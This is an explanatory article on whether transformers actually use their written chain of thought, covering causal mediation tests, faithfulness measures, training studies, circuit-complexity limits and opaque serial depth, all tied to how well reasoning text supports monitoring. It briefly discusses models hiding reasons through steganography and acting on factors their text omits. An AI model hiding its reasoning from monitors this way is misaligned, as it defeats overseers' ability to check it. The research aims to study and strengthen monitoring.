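# Whether a language model can ignore its own chain of thought

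## Question, reasoning text and answer: how a transformer uses each

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Asked how many pens are in three boxes of 12 plus 5 loose ones, a model might write 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 + 5 = 41, then answer 41. Language models do better on many problems when they write out such steps first, and recent "reasoning models" do so by default. The text also reads like an explanation because its last step leads to the answer, so readers naturally suppose that the model reached the answer by taking those steps.

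The question remains part of the model's input while it produces the answer, so the model can work directly from the question and leave some or all of the written steps unused. The steps may be correct, and may end in the same answer the model gives, without having influenced that answer.

This matters to developers because they use the reasoning text to check on their models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But this advantage can shrink as models change, and OpenAI's *Safety overview*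 (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Such checking can fail because the reasoning text lacks the information a monitor needs, because nobody can follow how the text presents it, or because the monitor misjudges information that is clearly stated. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) draws these distinctions and treats missing information as especially serious, because a text that adds nothing to the prompt cannot help even the best monitor. A chain of thought that the model doesn't use is prone to this fault, since it need not mention what determined the answer.

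### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a family of neural networks. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, at every token position. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) examines models with between 24 and 40 layers.

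Within a layer, attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at other positions, in proportions that the network computes anew for each text. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. At the end of the pass, the hidden state at the last position gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. A reasoning text of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 forward passes, and the answer takes a few more.

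A rule called the causal mask sets to zero the attention weight that any position places on later positions, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The text runs in the order question, reasoning, answer. Each reasoning token can therefore draw on the whole question and the reasoning so far, and each answer token can draw on the whole question and all of the reasoning.

The hidden state at the position of "36" in the reasoning has already taken in information from the question, layer after layer. An answer token that attends to that position can therefore receive more than the number 36. It can also receive facts about the question, or a partial result, that appear nowhere in the text, so a person reading the chain of thought can't see them.

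### Two ways to write the process

Let Q stand for the question or prompt, C for the reasoning text and A for the answer. The model first produces C given Q, and then A given both:

p(C, A | Q) = p(C | Q) × p(A | Q, C)

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe generation in the same two steps. The equation assumes nothing about how the model works, because any process that yields a C and an A obeys it. What matters is the second factor, in which Q stands beside C. A restricted process leaves Q out of that factor:

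p(C, A | Q) = p(C | Q) × p(A | C)

If a model predicts the answer from the reasoning text alone, the question can affect the answer only by affecting what the reasoning says. An ordinary transformer does not work this way, but researchers can impose this restriction. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained models with this restriction, which they call Markovian language models.

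The question Q can influence the answer A by two paths. On the mediated path, Q affects the reasoning text C, which in turn affects A. The direct path covers any influence of Q on A that does not pass through C. Because C is only the text, the direct path includes information about the question that travels in the hidden states at reasoning positions but does not appear in the words. Of the two equations, only the unrestricted one allows a direct path.

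An ordinary model can fall anywhere between two extremes. In complete bypass, changing only C never changes p(A | Q, C), so the reasoning has no effect and the model produces the answer through the direct path. At the other extreme, changing only Q never changes p(A | Q, C), so the answer depends only on the reasoning, as in the restricted form. A model between these extremes shows partial reliance, where the answer depends on the reasoning and also, separately, on the question.

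Faithfulness, a related but different idea, is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The usual reference is a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who defined it as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Bypass casts doubt on faithfulness but does not disprove it, since a model might carry out the same steps internally without using the ones it wrote down.

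Omission is even weaker evidence. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a transformer spreads its computation over many layers and positions, so any description of it in sentences has to compress it and leave things out. A text can omit one influence and still describe the others accurately. An influence can even follow the mediated path without being mentioned. For example, a hint in the prompt may change which steps the model writes, and those steps may then change the answer, even though the word "hint" never appears.

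### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) propose that faithful reasoning requires three properties, which they measure with entropies, divergences between distributions, and gradients.

Sufficiency means that the reasoning text alone contains enough to determine the answer. Formally, the entropy H(A | C) is low. This is the average uncertainty about the answer A that remains after reading the reasoning C. It is zero if the text determines the answer, and one bit if it leaves two answers equally likely. Vague or off-topic reasoning leaves it high.

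Completeness means that, once the reasoning is known, the question adds nothing further about the model's answer. In symbols, I(Q; A | C) is near zero. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is the drop in uncertainty that comes from learning the question after reading the reasoning:

I(Q; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | Q, C)

The reasoning is necessary if the model would not have given this answer without it, or if the model changes its answer when the reasoning changes. We cannot establish this from any entropy calculated from ordinary transcripts. We have to intervene by replacing the reasoning text C with a different text and observing the answer A.

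The pens example shows why a model can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a model works out 41 from the question alone, then writes text that always ends in the number it has already reached. A reader can predict the answer from the text, and the question adds nothing to that prediction, so the reasoning is sufficient and complete over any number of transcripts. But if the text is replaced with one that ends in 43, the model still answers 41, so necessity fails. Reasoning can therefore be complete on transcripts even when the model gets its answer entirely through the direct path from the question.

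Suppose instead that the reasoning text says only that the boxes hold 36 pens, and the model takes the 5 loose pens from the question. The reasoning is necessary, because changing 36 to 48 in the text changes the answer. It is neither sufficient nor complete, because a reader couldn't get to 41 without knowing about the loose pens. If a model answers at random, its reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is trivially complete, because nothing predicts the answer and so the question adds nothing to the reasoning.

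Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but sufficiency implies completeness if it is read strictly, to mean that the text fully determines the model's answer. H(A | Q, C) cannot be negative, so by the formula for completeness, I(Q; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C). When the text fully determines the answer, H(A | C) is zero, and the question can add no further information about the answer.

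Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by having another language model predict the answer from the text, so that the model under study does not grade itself. By this measure, the text can be sufficient even when the model's answer does not follow from it. Suppose the prompt hints that the answer is 43, the text calculates 41, and the model answers 43. The other model would predict 41 with low uncertainty, although the model under study followed the hint.

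### Reading the two effects off an example

The mathematics for separating the two paths predates language models. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with hiring. An applicant's sex might affect the decision directly, and might also affect it through the applicant's qualifications. To find the direct effect, one asks what the employer would have done had the sex been different and the qualifications the same. The same test applies to a language model, with the question (Q) in place of sex, the reasoning text (C) in place of qualifications and the answer (A) in place of the decision. One changes Q while holding C fixed and checks whether A changes.

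This is often impossible with people because, as Pearl notes, it would require testing the same individuals both with and without the treatment. The same language model can be tested under both conditions. A researcher can restore the same starting point as often as needed, paste in any question with any reasoning text, and read the probability of each answer from the network.

In this invented example, Q is the question of how many pens there are in three boxes of 12 plus 5 loose pens, and C is reasoning that ends in 41. The researcher first runs the model on Q and C. She then keeps the question but changes the reasoning so that it ends in 43. Finally, she restores the original reasoning and changes the question to four boxes, which makes the right answer 53.

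| Question | Reasoning concludes | Probability of 41 | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes | 41 | 0.98 | none |
| Three boxes | 43 | 0.38 | 43, with 0.60 |
| Four boxes | 41 | 0.70 | 53, with 0.28 |

Write C′ for the altered reasoning and Q′ for the altered question. The effect of the reasoning is the fall in the probability of 41 when only the reasoning changes:

p(41 | Q, C) − p(41 | Q, C′) = 0.98 − 0.38 = 0.60

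The direct effect of the question is the fall when only the question changes:

p(41 | Q, C) − p(41 | Q′, C) = 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28

Both are well above zero, so the model relies partly on the reasoning text. Its answer usually follows the text, even when the text is wrong or belongs to a different question. But the 0.28 on 53 can only have come through the direct path from question to answer, since 53 follows from the altered question and appears nowhere in the reasoning.

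The two effects add up to 0.88. They need not add up to 1, because they come from separate alterations of different sizes, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. The 0.38 that stays on 41 after the reasoning changes is also ambiguous. If the researcher altered only the last line, the reasoning still includes the 36 pens in the boxes and the 5 extra pens, and the model may have worked out 41 from those lines without using the question.

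The direct effect of the question on the answer also depends on which reasoning text the researcher holds fixed. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and whose treatment works only in the presence of aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but it does have one if aspirin is held at some other level. Similarly, a question may have little direct effect when the reasoning text is a full calculation and a large one when the text is vague or blank. Any single figure for the direct effect is therefore specific to a particular reasoning text C.

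The altered text in the pen example contains an arbitrary error, which shows whether the model depends on its reasoning at all. To measure how much a change in the question affects the answer through the reasoning, the replacement must be the text the model would have written for the altered question. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) built their experiments this way in *Making Reasoning Matter*. One of their questions asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version asks about Neptune. They obtained reasoning for both versions and swapped it. The Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning gives the indirect effect, and the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning gives the direct effect. The same test on the pen example would keep the question about three boxes and insert the reasoning for four, which ends in 53.

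## Why nothing in the architecture forces the answer through the reasoning

Because a transformer can still read the question Q when it produces the answer A, it can disregard the reasoning text C or rely on it only in part, as Viteri and colleagues briefly point out. The full argument has three premises:

- The model computes the answer from Q and C together.
- The functions a transformer can represent include some that ignore C or give it little weight.
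- Ordinary training rewards a correct answer whichever path produced it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The premise about inputs holds because the causal mask hides neither Q nor C from the answer positions.

How much the network uses each of them depends on its weights. It can place nearly all of an answer position's attention on the question, or nearly all of it on the reasoning. Write g(A | Q) for a prediction made from the question alone and h(A | C) for one made from the reasoning alone. One simple family of functions blends the two:

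p(A | Q, C) = λ g(A | Q) + (1 − λ) h(A | C)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the model bypasses its reasoning, at λ = 0 the answer depends only on the reasoning, and at values in between it depends partly on the reasoning. Real networks may not blend the two this simply, but they can represent both extremes. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with causal graphs. The left-to-right design allows an arrow from every earlier part of the text to every later part, but a model can behave as if some arrows were missing.

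A model can always ignore its chain of thought, but it will lose accuracy unless it can work out the answer directly from the question. The network's depth limits which questions it can answer that way.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses) both adjust the weights to raise the probability of the next token in a text, so at the answer they reduce −log p(A | Q, C). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common method for training reasoning models, has the model write its own reasoning and answer, and rewards it when the answer is right. Neither objective contains a term for the path the model takes to the answer. If g and h both give 41 with certainty in the pens example, then every value of λ gives 41 and scores the same on the training objective.

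The model can therefore rely on C but doesn't have to. Training that rewards correct answers favours whichever path is more accurate. If a model gets 60% of some class of questions right directly and 90% right by following its written steps, the reward pushes it towards following the steps. If the figures were reversed, the reward would push it towards bypassing them.

These points suggest looking for bypass on questions that are easy for the model and on tasks where its written steps are unreliable, but they don't establish how often it happens. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) found that models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and didn't use it at all in others.

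### Four causal structures

Bao and colleagues tried to find out which arrows are active in particular models. They divided each exchange into an instruction, a reasoning text and an answer, and kept the question itself the same throughout. Their "instruction" is therefore the wording around a fixed question, including any hint about the answer. They distinguished four structures:

- **Causal chain:** the instruction affects the reasoning, and only the reasoning affects the answer.
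- **Common cause:** the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer.
- **Full connection:** the instruction and the reasoning both affect the answer.
- **Isolation:** neither affects the answer, which comes straight from the question or from chance.

Common cause and isolation both leave C unused, so both amount to bypass unless the model is guessing.

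To test whether the reasoning affects the answer, Bao and colleagues kept the instruction and replaced the model's reasoning. One replacement was a correct worked solution, which four of their six datasets supplied. The other was a corrupted copy of the model's own reasoning, with the numbers replaced by random digits in math problems or the last third of the statements negated in logic problems. To test whether the instruction affects the answer, they kept the reasoning and changed the instruction. They either had GPT-4 rewrite it, for example to tell the model to solve the problem as a chef or a detective would, or added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They counted an effect as present if accuracy changed significantly at the 1% level.

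GPT-3.5 Turbo showed three of the four structures:

| Condition | Word problems (GSM8K) | Six-digit addition | Three-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reasoning | 74.2% | 78.2% | 45.4% |
| Correct reasoning inserted | 100% | 76.8% | 63.8% |
| Corrupted reasoning inserted | 1.8% | 76.4% | 0% |
| Own reasoning, wrong answer suggested | 74.6% | 22.8% | 41.2% |
| Structure | Causal chain | Common cause | Full connection |

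On addition, neither correct nor corrupted reasoning made a significant difference, but a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by more than half with the reasoning unchanged. On multiplication, the suggestion had a significant effect only when the model had the correct worked solution in its context, and there it lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 48.8%.

The addition result is what we would expect from the argument. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 96.2% of these sums right when it answered at once, but only 67.4% when it wrote out the steps first. In 64.8% of its responses, and 74.4% of GPT-4's, the written steps were wrong but the answer was right. A model that simply added up what it had written would not have reached those answers.

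Bao and colleagues tested four models on six tasks each and classed the 24 combinations as 4 causal chains, 5 common cause, 10 full connection and 5 isolation. The reasoning text had no detectable effect on the answer in the 10 common-cause and isolation cases. In Mistral-7B, the one family they followed through its training stages, further training weakened this effect. Altering the reasoning changed accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points in the base model, 17.9 after supervised fine-tuning and 13.8 after training on human preferences.

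These labels are rough. Llama 2 7B got only 0.2% of the multiplications right, so corrupting its reasoning could hardly lower its accuracy, and its "isolation" label means very little. The labels also depend on how the reasoning was altered. Bao and colleagues found that shuffling the steps or mixing up names typically made a model disregard the altered text and reason afresh. They chose alterations that kept the model following the text, which makes an effect of C easier to find.

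A "causal chain" in this scheme also does not rule out a direct path from the question to the answer, because the researchers never changed the question. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy was 94.8% with its own reasoning and 93.2% when that reasoning contained random digits, so it must usually have recovered the right numbers from the question. Bao and colleagues still classed it as a chain because inserting correct reasoning raised its accuracy to 100%.

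### The same test on reasoning models

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models, which write a long exploratory "thinking" text, then a shorter worked solution, then the answer. The researchers altered the thinking and the solution separately, and tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks each.

| Structure | Ordinary models, 2024 study (24 cases) | Ordinary models, 2025 study (30 cases) | Reasoning models, 2025 study (30 cases) |
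|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Common cause | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Full connection | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Isolation | 5 | 8 | 1 |

Causal chains made up 30% of cases for ordinary models and 63% for reasoning models. The written reasoning had no detectable effect in 14 of 30 cases for ordinary models and 2 of 30 for reasoning models.

DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, got 99% of three-digit multiplications right. Its accuracy was 98.8% with scrambled thinking, 98.2% with a wrong answer suggested in the instruction, and 65.2% with a scrambled solution. On all six tasks its answers followed the worked solution, and scrambling the thinking lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The thinking may well have shaped the solution, but the researchers held the solution fixed while they scrambled the thinking, so they could only detect a direct effect on the answer.

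The comparison between the two kinds of model is not as clean as the percentages make it look. Four of the five ordinary models were tested on GSM8K, while the reasoning models were tested on MATH500, a set of harder problems. The labels also depend on which alterations to the reasoning are counted. The 2024 study classified GPT-4 on GSM8K as a causal chain and the 2025 study classified it as isolation, although both reported 93.2% accuracy under corrupted reasoning. The label changed because the later study dropped the test with correct reasoning. For similar reasons, the label for GPT-4 on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, changed from full connection to causal chain.

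Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models that had learned only by imitating a stronger model's reasoning formed causal chains on three of six tasks, the same number as an ordinary model built on the same base as one of them. The two models whose training included reinforcement learning formed causal chains on five of six. To test the effect directly, the researchers applied reinforcement learning on mathematical problems to a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the number of tasks on which it formed causal chains rose from one to four.

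Yet the training did not make this small model depend more on its reasoning. Corrupting the reasoning reduced accuracy by an average of 61.2% across the tasks before the training and 58.7% after it. The labels changed because wrong suggestions in the instruction did slightly less damage after the training, 5.5% instead of 7.5%. On LogiQA, a set of logic exam questions, a fall from 3.1% to 1.9% was enough to change the label from full connection to causal chain.

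### How training chooses between the two paths

Commercial models have long and mostly secret training histories, so it is hard to tell why one uses its reasoning and another doesn't. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on a task where they could control how reliable the question and the reasoning were.

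Each training example is a short chain of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The opening expression is Q, the middle one is C and the final number is A (−1, which wraps round to 96). The model can reach A from C with one operation or from Q with two. Answering from C counts as step-by-step reasoning, and answering from Q counts as bypass, which Wang and colleagues call skip-step reasoning.

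They then added noise. With probability ε₁ they replaced one of the two multiplied numbers in Q with a random number, and with probability ε₂ they did the same to the 18 in C. They did not change the answer, so a corrupted C leads to the wrong answer while Q still leads to the right one. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, a model that answers from C is right about 90% of the time, and a model that answers from Q about 99%.

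Wang and colleagues tested for bypass by replacing the intermediate number with a random one and counting how often the model's top answer stayed the same. On clean data the answer always changed, so the model had learned to use C. This is notable because, with no noise, it could have achieved zero loss by answering from Q, from C or from any mixture of the two.

As the noise in C increased, the models kept using C up to a threshold, then switched abruptly to bypassing it. This threshold depended on the noise in Q and was higher than that noise, so the models still relied on the written step even when the question had become slightly more reliable.

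The switch could also happen within a single training run. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, the model learned the format within the first 1,000 steps and then learned to answer from C, with about 90% accuracy. It then entered a mixed phase, in which it spread its probability almost evenly over all the numbers whenever Q and C disagreed. Finally, it learned to answer from Q, and accuracy rose to about 99%. With both noise levels at 0.1, the model was still in the mixed phase when training ended after 62,500 steps. With the noise mostly in the question (ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.01), it settled on answering from C.

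Wang and colleagues attribute the early preference for C to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simpler of two rules when both fit the data about equally well. When they lengthened the question to (a + b) × c − d, so that the direct path took three operations while the path from C still took one, the models tolerated more noise in C before switching. The researchers also changed the modulus to 29, however, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. In another test, they swapped the two expressions, putting the simple one in the place of the question and the long one in the place of the reasoning. The model still answered from the simple expression and now ignored the "reasoning", which suggests that its choice depended on how easy an expression was to use rather than on where it appeared.

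The training objective may not distinguish between using the written step and bypassing it, but training can still make one more likely, and here the model learned to use the written step by default. It learned to bypass the written steps when the training data contained errors in those steps more often than in the questions, but still had correct answers. Nobody knows how common that is in the text that large models learn from. Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged training on worked examples may reduce reliance on the reasoning.

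Larger models may be more prone to this. With five layers instead of three, the model switched to bypass between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps and spent little time in the earlier phases. But these are tiny networks with one reasoning step. The final phase sometimes changed with the random seed, and the experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is weaker evidence. In a version of the task modulo 38, with chains such as (a − b) × c → d × c → A, they looked at cases where c is 0, 2 or 19, which often reveal the answer. Altering the intermediate number d changed the answer less often in these cases, and they took this as a sign that shortcuts encourage the model to bypass its reasoning. Arithmetic explains some of this effect, because when c is 0 the answer is 0 whatever d is, so even a model that followed its reasoning perfectly would give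 the same answer.

### Does bypass make the text a bad explanation?

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) accepts that models don't always answer from the reasoning alone but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. Researchers can't directly check whether a text reflects how a model reached its answer, because in general nobody knows how the model reached it. They have therefore tested an easier question, whether the answer depends only on the reasoning text, as in the pure chain Q → C → A. Nostalgebraist argues that this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect the model's actual reasoning, and that it may not be desirable.

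A chain of thought can accurately describe how the model reached its answer without affecting that answer. On an easy question, the model may work out the answer internally before it writes anything, then write out that process as reasoning and its result as the answer.

Even if the answer depends only on the written reasoning, a reader can still be misled, because the answer may depend on the text in a way that no reader can see. A model might write an argument that appears to support its answer for one reason while hiding another reason in its choice of words, which is called steganography.

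To consider whether a model's answer should always follow its stated reasoning, nostalgebraist imagines a psychology experiment. Someone asks you which language people in Paris mostly speak. A machine takes over your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. Then the machine switches off and you have to finish the sentence. If you truthfully say "French", the experimenter marks you as unfaithful to your reasoning. Experiments that plant errors in a model's reasoning put the model in the same position.

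The transcript case is a good reason to doubt that bypassed reasoning must be false. But right answers are some evidence of sound steps only when the answer depends on those steps, because then a bad step will often produce a bad answer. If the model bypasses the steps, the text may still be accurate, but we need other evidence to believe it, such as measurements inside the network. In one case the text was clearly inaccurate. GPT-4 wrote wrong steps and right answers for 74.4% of its additions, so those steps cannot have been a transcript of the calculation that produced the answers.

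The steganography case, by contrast, counts against the remedies. Making the answer depend on C alone guarantees that whatever decided the answer is somewhere in the text, but a person may not be able to read it there.

If a model overrules a mistake planted in its reasoning, as in the Paris case, then it has a direct path to the answer and can use it. This does not show that the model used that path in an ordinary run, where the question and the reasoning agree. Most users would want the model to overrule the mistake and say "French". But the same ability makes the model harder to monitor, because a model that can set aside a mistaken text can also set aside a harmless-looking one and act on something the text does not mention.

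Nostalgebraist also expects the text to matter most on hard problems, which require more consecutive steps of computation than one forward pass provides, so the model has to carry intermediate results in the words it writes. If so, bypass on six-digit addition would be weak evidence about problems that the model cannot solve without writing.

Later papers apply different standards to the reasoning text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that current reasoning texts can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests a weaker requirement in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which is that the text contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. Its experiments suggest that the text might meet this requirement.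 The two positions are compatible because a text can give a monitor useful clues and still be a poor basis for explaining why the model gave a particular answer. Bypass is a bigger problem for explanation than for monitoring.

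## What theory says a model can do without its reasoning text

Nostalgebraist expects written reasoning to matter most on hard problems, and there is a mathematical basis for this. If a question needs more consecutive steps than a model's architecture allows in one forward pass, no amount of training will let the model answer it reliably without writing out its reasoning.

### Why writing a token adds steps

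In one task, a model is given five numbered cups in a row and a long list of moves, such as "swap the first and third cups" or "shift every cup one place to the left", and must work out where each cup ends up. The order of the moves matters, so the model cannot just count how often each one occurs. In mathematical terms, each move is a permutation, and the task is to compose them.

Each layer of a transformer draws only on the layer below, so information from the question passes through at most 24 layers on its way to the output of a 24-layer model. A longer list of moves gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. If one layer could combine the moves in pairs, the next could combine the pairs into fours, and ten layers would cover about a thousand moves. But for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long for this method.

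Extra reasoning positions do not change this by themselves. The answer position can read the hidden states at those positions, but it can use a state from layer 10 only from layer 11 upwards. An intermediate result has the full set of layers available again only when the model outputs it as a token and the software feeds that token back in at the first layer. After each move, the model can write down the current arrangement, say "3 1 2 5 4", and the next few passes only have to apply one more move to it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe writing down an intermediate result as resetting its depth to zero.

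### How the length of the reasoning changes what a model can compute

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates make counting possible, so TC⁰ includes multiplying, sorting and adding up long lists of numbers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

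Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of tokens the model writes before answering:

| Tokens written | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the five cups |
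| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

They found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of tokens helps, so a few words of reasoning on a very long problem may add little. The abilities in the last two rows come from constructions in which the transformer simulates one step of a machine with each token. They assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

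Li and colleagues prove a related result for transformers that store every number with a fixed number of bits. With T written tokens, such a model can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Each token records the output of one gate, and the next forward pass looks up the two values it needs and computes the next gate. For the five cups, n tokens are enough for a list of n moves. Without written tokens, no transformer of fixed depth can handle lists of every length, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth may grow in proportion to log n. Most complexity theorists accept that conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

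They also trained small transformers on the task. Without a chain of thought, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one number out of five. Models that wrote out the partial results did far better. The partial results could have helped by giving the models more to learn from, so the researchers trained other models to predict the same results at the positions of the question, without writing them out and reading them back. These models still could not solve the task well. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, the same extra training was enough for shallow models to do well on inputs of reasonable length.

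### Opaque serial depth

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a numerical measure for particular models. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between points that a person can read. In an ordinary language model those points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

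The formal definition of opaque serial depth treats the model's whole run, including the feeding of output tokens back in as input, as one circuit and marks some of its nodes as interpretable. Each marked node is a function of earlier marked nodes. The depth of that function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, among circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of model parameters. The size limit rules out lookup tables, which would be shallow but enormous. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any of these functions.

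Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the network's own operations already form one. Each gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. A sum of k numbers takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

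- **First hidden layer:** one multiplication and one activation function, for a depth of 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** one multiplication, two rounds of addition and one activation function, for a depth of 4.
- **Output:** one multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. The same method gives 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, the smallest and largest models analyzed from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family. Longer texts barely raise the total. For the 1B model, it is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length in tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 adds only 40.

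These figures count additions and multiplications, and a single recognisable step of reasoning may take a great many of them. They are upper limits on what a model can do without writing it out, so a high figure does not show that the model does any unwritten reasoning.

The measure is most useful for comparing architectures. Some experimental models feed a hidden state back into the network instead of a token. If nobody can read those states, the depth is multiplied by roughly the number of such steps. If a model can store unreadable vectors in a permanent memory and build on them later, neither its size nor the length of its text limits the depth.

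All this depends on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes the current tokens and a vector for each position to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper bound of 608,016 if those intermediate states are unreadable, 28.6 times the 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the states are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

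They argue for the lower figure. When they limited each vector to information about its eight most probable tokens, or about tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did equally well on benchmarks. Most tokens above 3% were guesses at the final text at or near that position. Many of the top eight were harder to interpret, though often because the model was already confident in one token and the other seven were arbitrary. The usual depth is also lower than the worst case, because the model typically stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

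Their table also gives a reason for caution about small differences. Among the Gemma 4 models, the 26B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, has a bound of 21,235, while the dense 31B model has a bound of 13,750. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones. Both bounds come from an automatic calculator, which overestimated the hand-calculated bounds for Gemma 3 by about 28%, so part of the gap may reflect how engineers wrote the code.

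In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (September 2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a standard for which nodes count as readable. A node qualifies if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. Developers must not have added new kinds of output since, or changed the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. Training must also not pass gradients back through the node. DiffusionGemma's vectors fail this test, so the model counts as deep even though Engels and colleagues could read much of the vectors' content.

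The new standard also changes the gates. Each may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ of them. The bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model is the same, so figures from the two definitions are not comparable. For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

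with each logarithm rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, d = 1,152 and S = 32,768, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count.

By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that continued scaling would double the depth only every three to four years. For closed models, they cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think greater depth may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, but say the cause is unclear.

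They also acknowledge that the measure misleads in one case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, repeats a normalisation procedure that adds 12,200 to its depth. Each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so the procedure could hardly do any hidden reasoning.

### The ceiling of a task

Whether a model needs its reasoning text depends on the task as well as the model's depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit (one of fixed depth and polynomial size, as in TC⁰) can reach on it. It then proves limits on what a trained transformer can do after someone replaces its reasoning text.

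Their Necessity theorem covers any replacement that does not depend on what the original reasoning contained, such as dots, random tokens or a restatement of the question:

accuracy with replaced reasoning ≤ ceiling

The Depth theorem covers attempts to imitate the reasoning with a shallow process, which could be a fixed number of forward passes:

accuracy with own reasoning − ceiling ≤ imitation error

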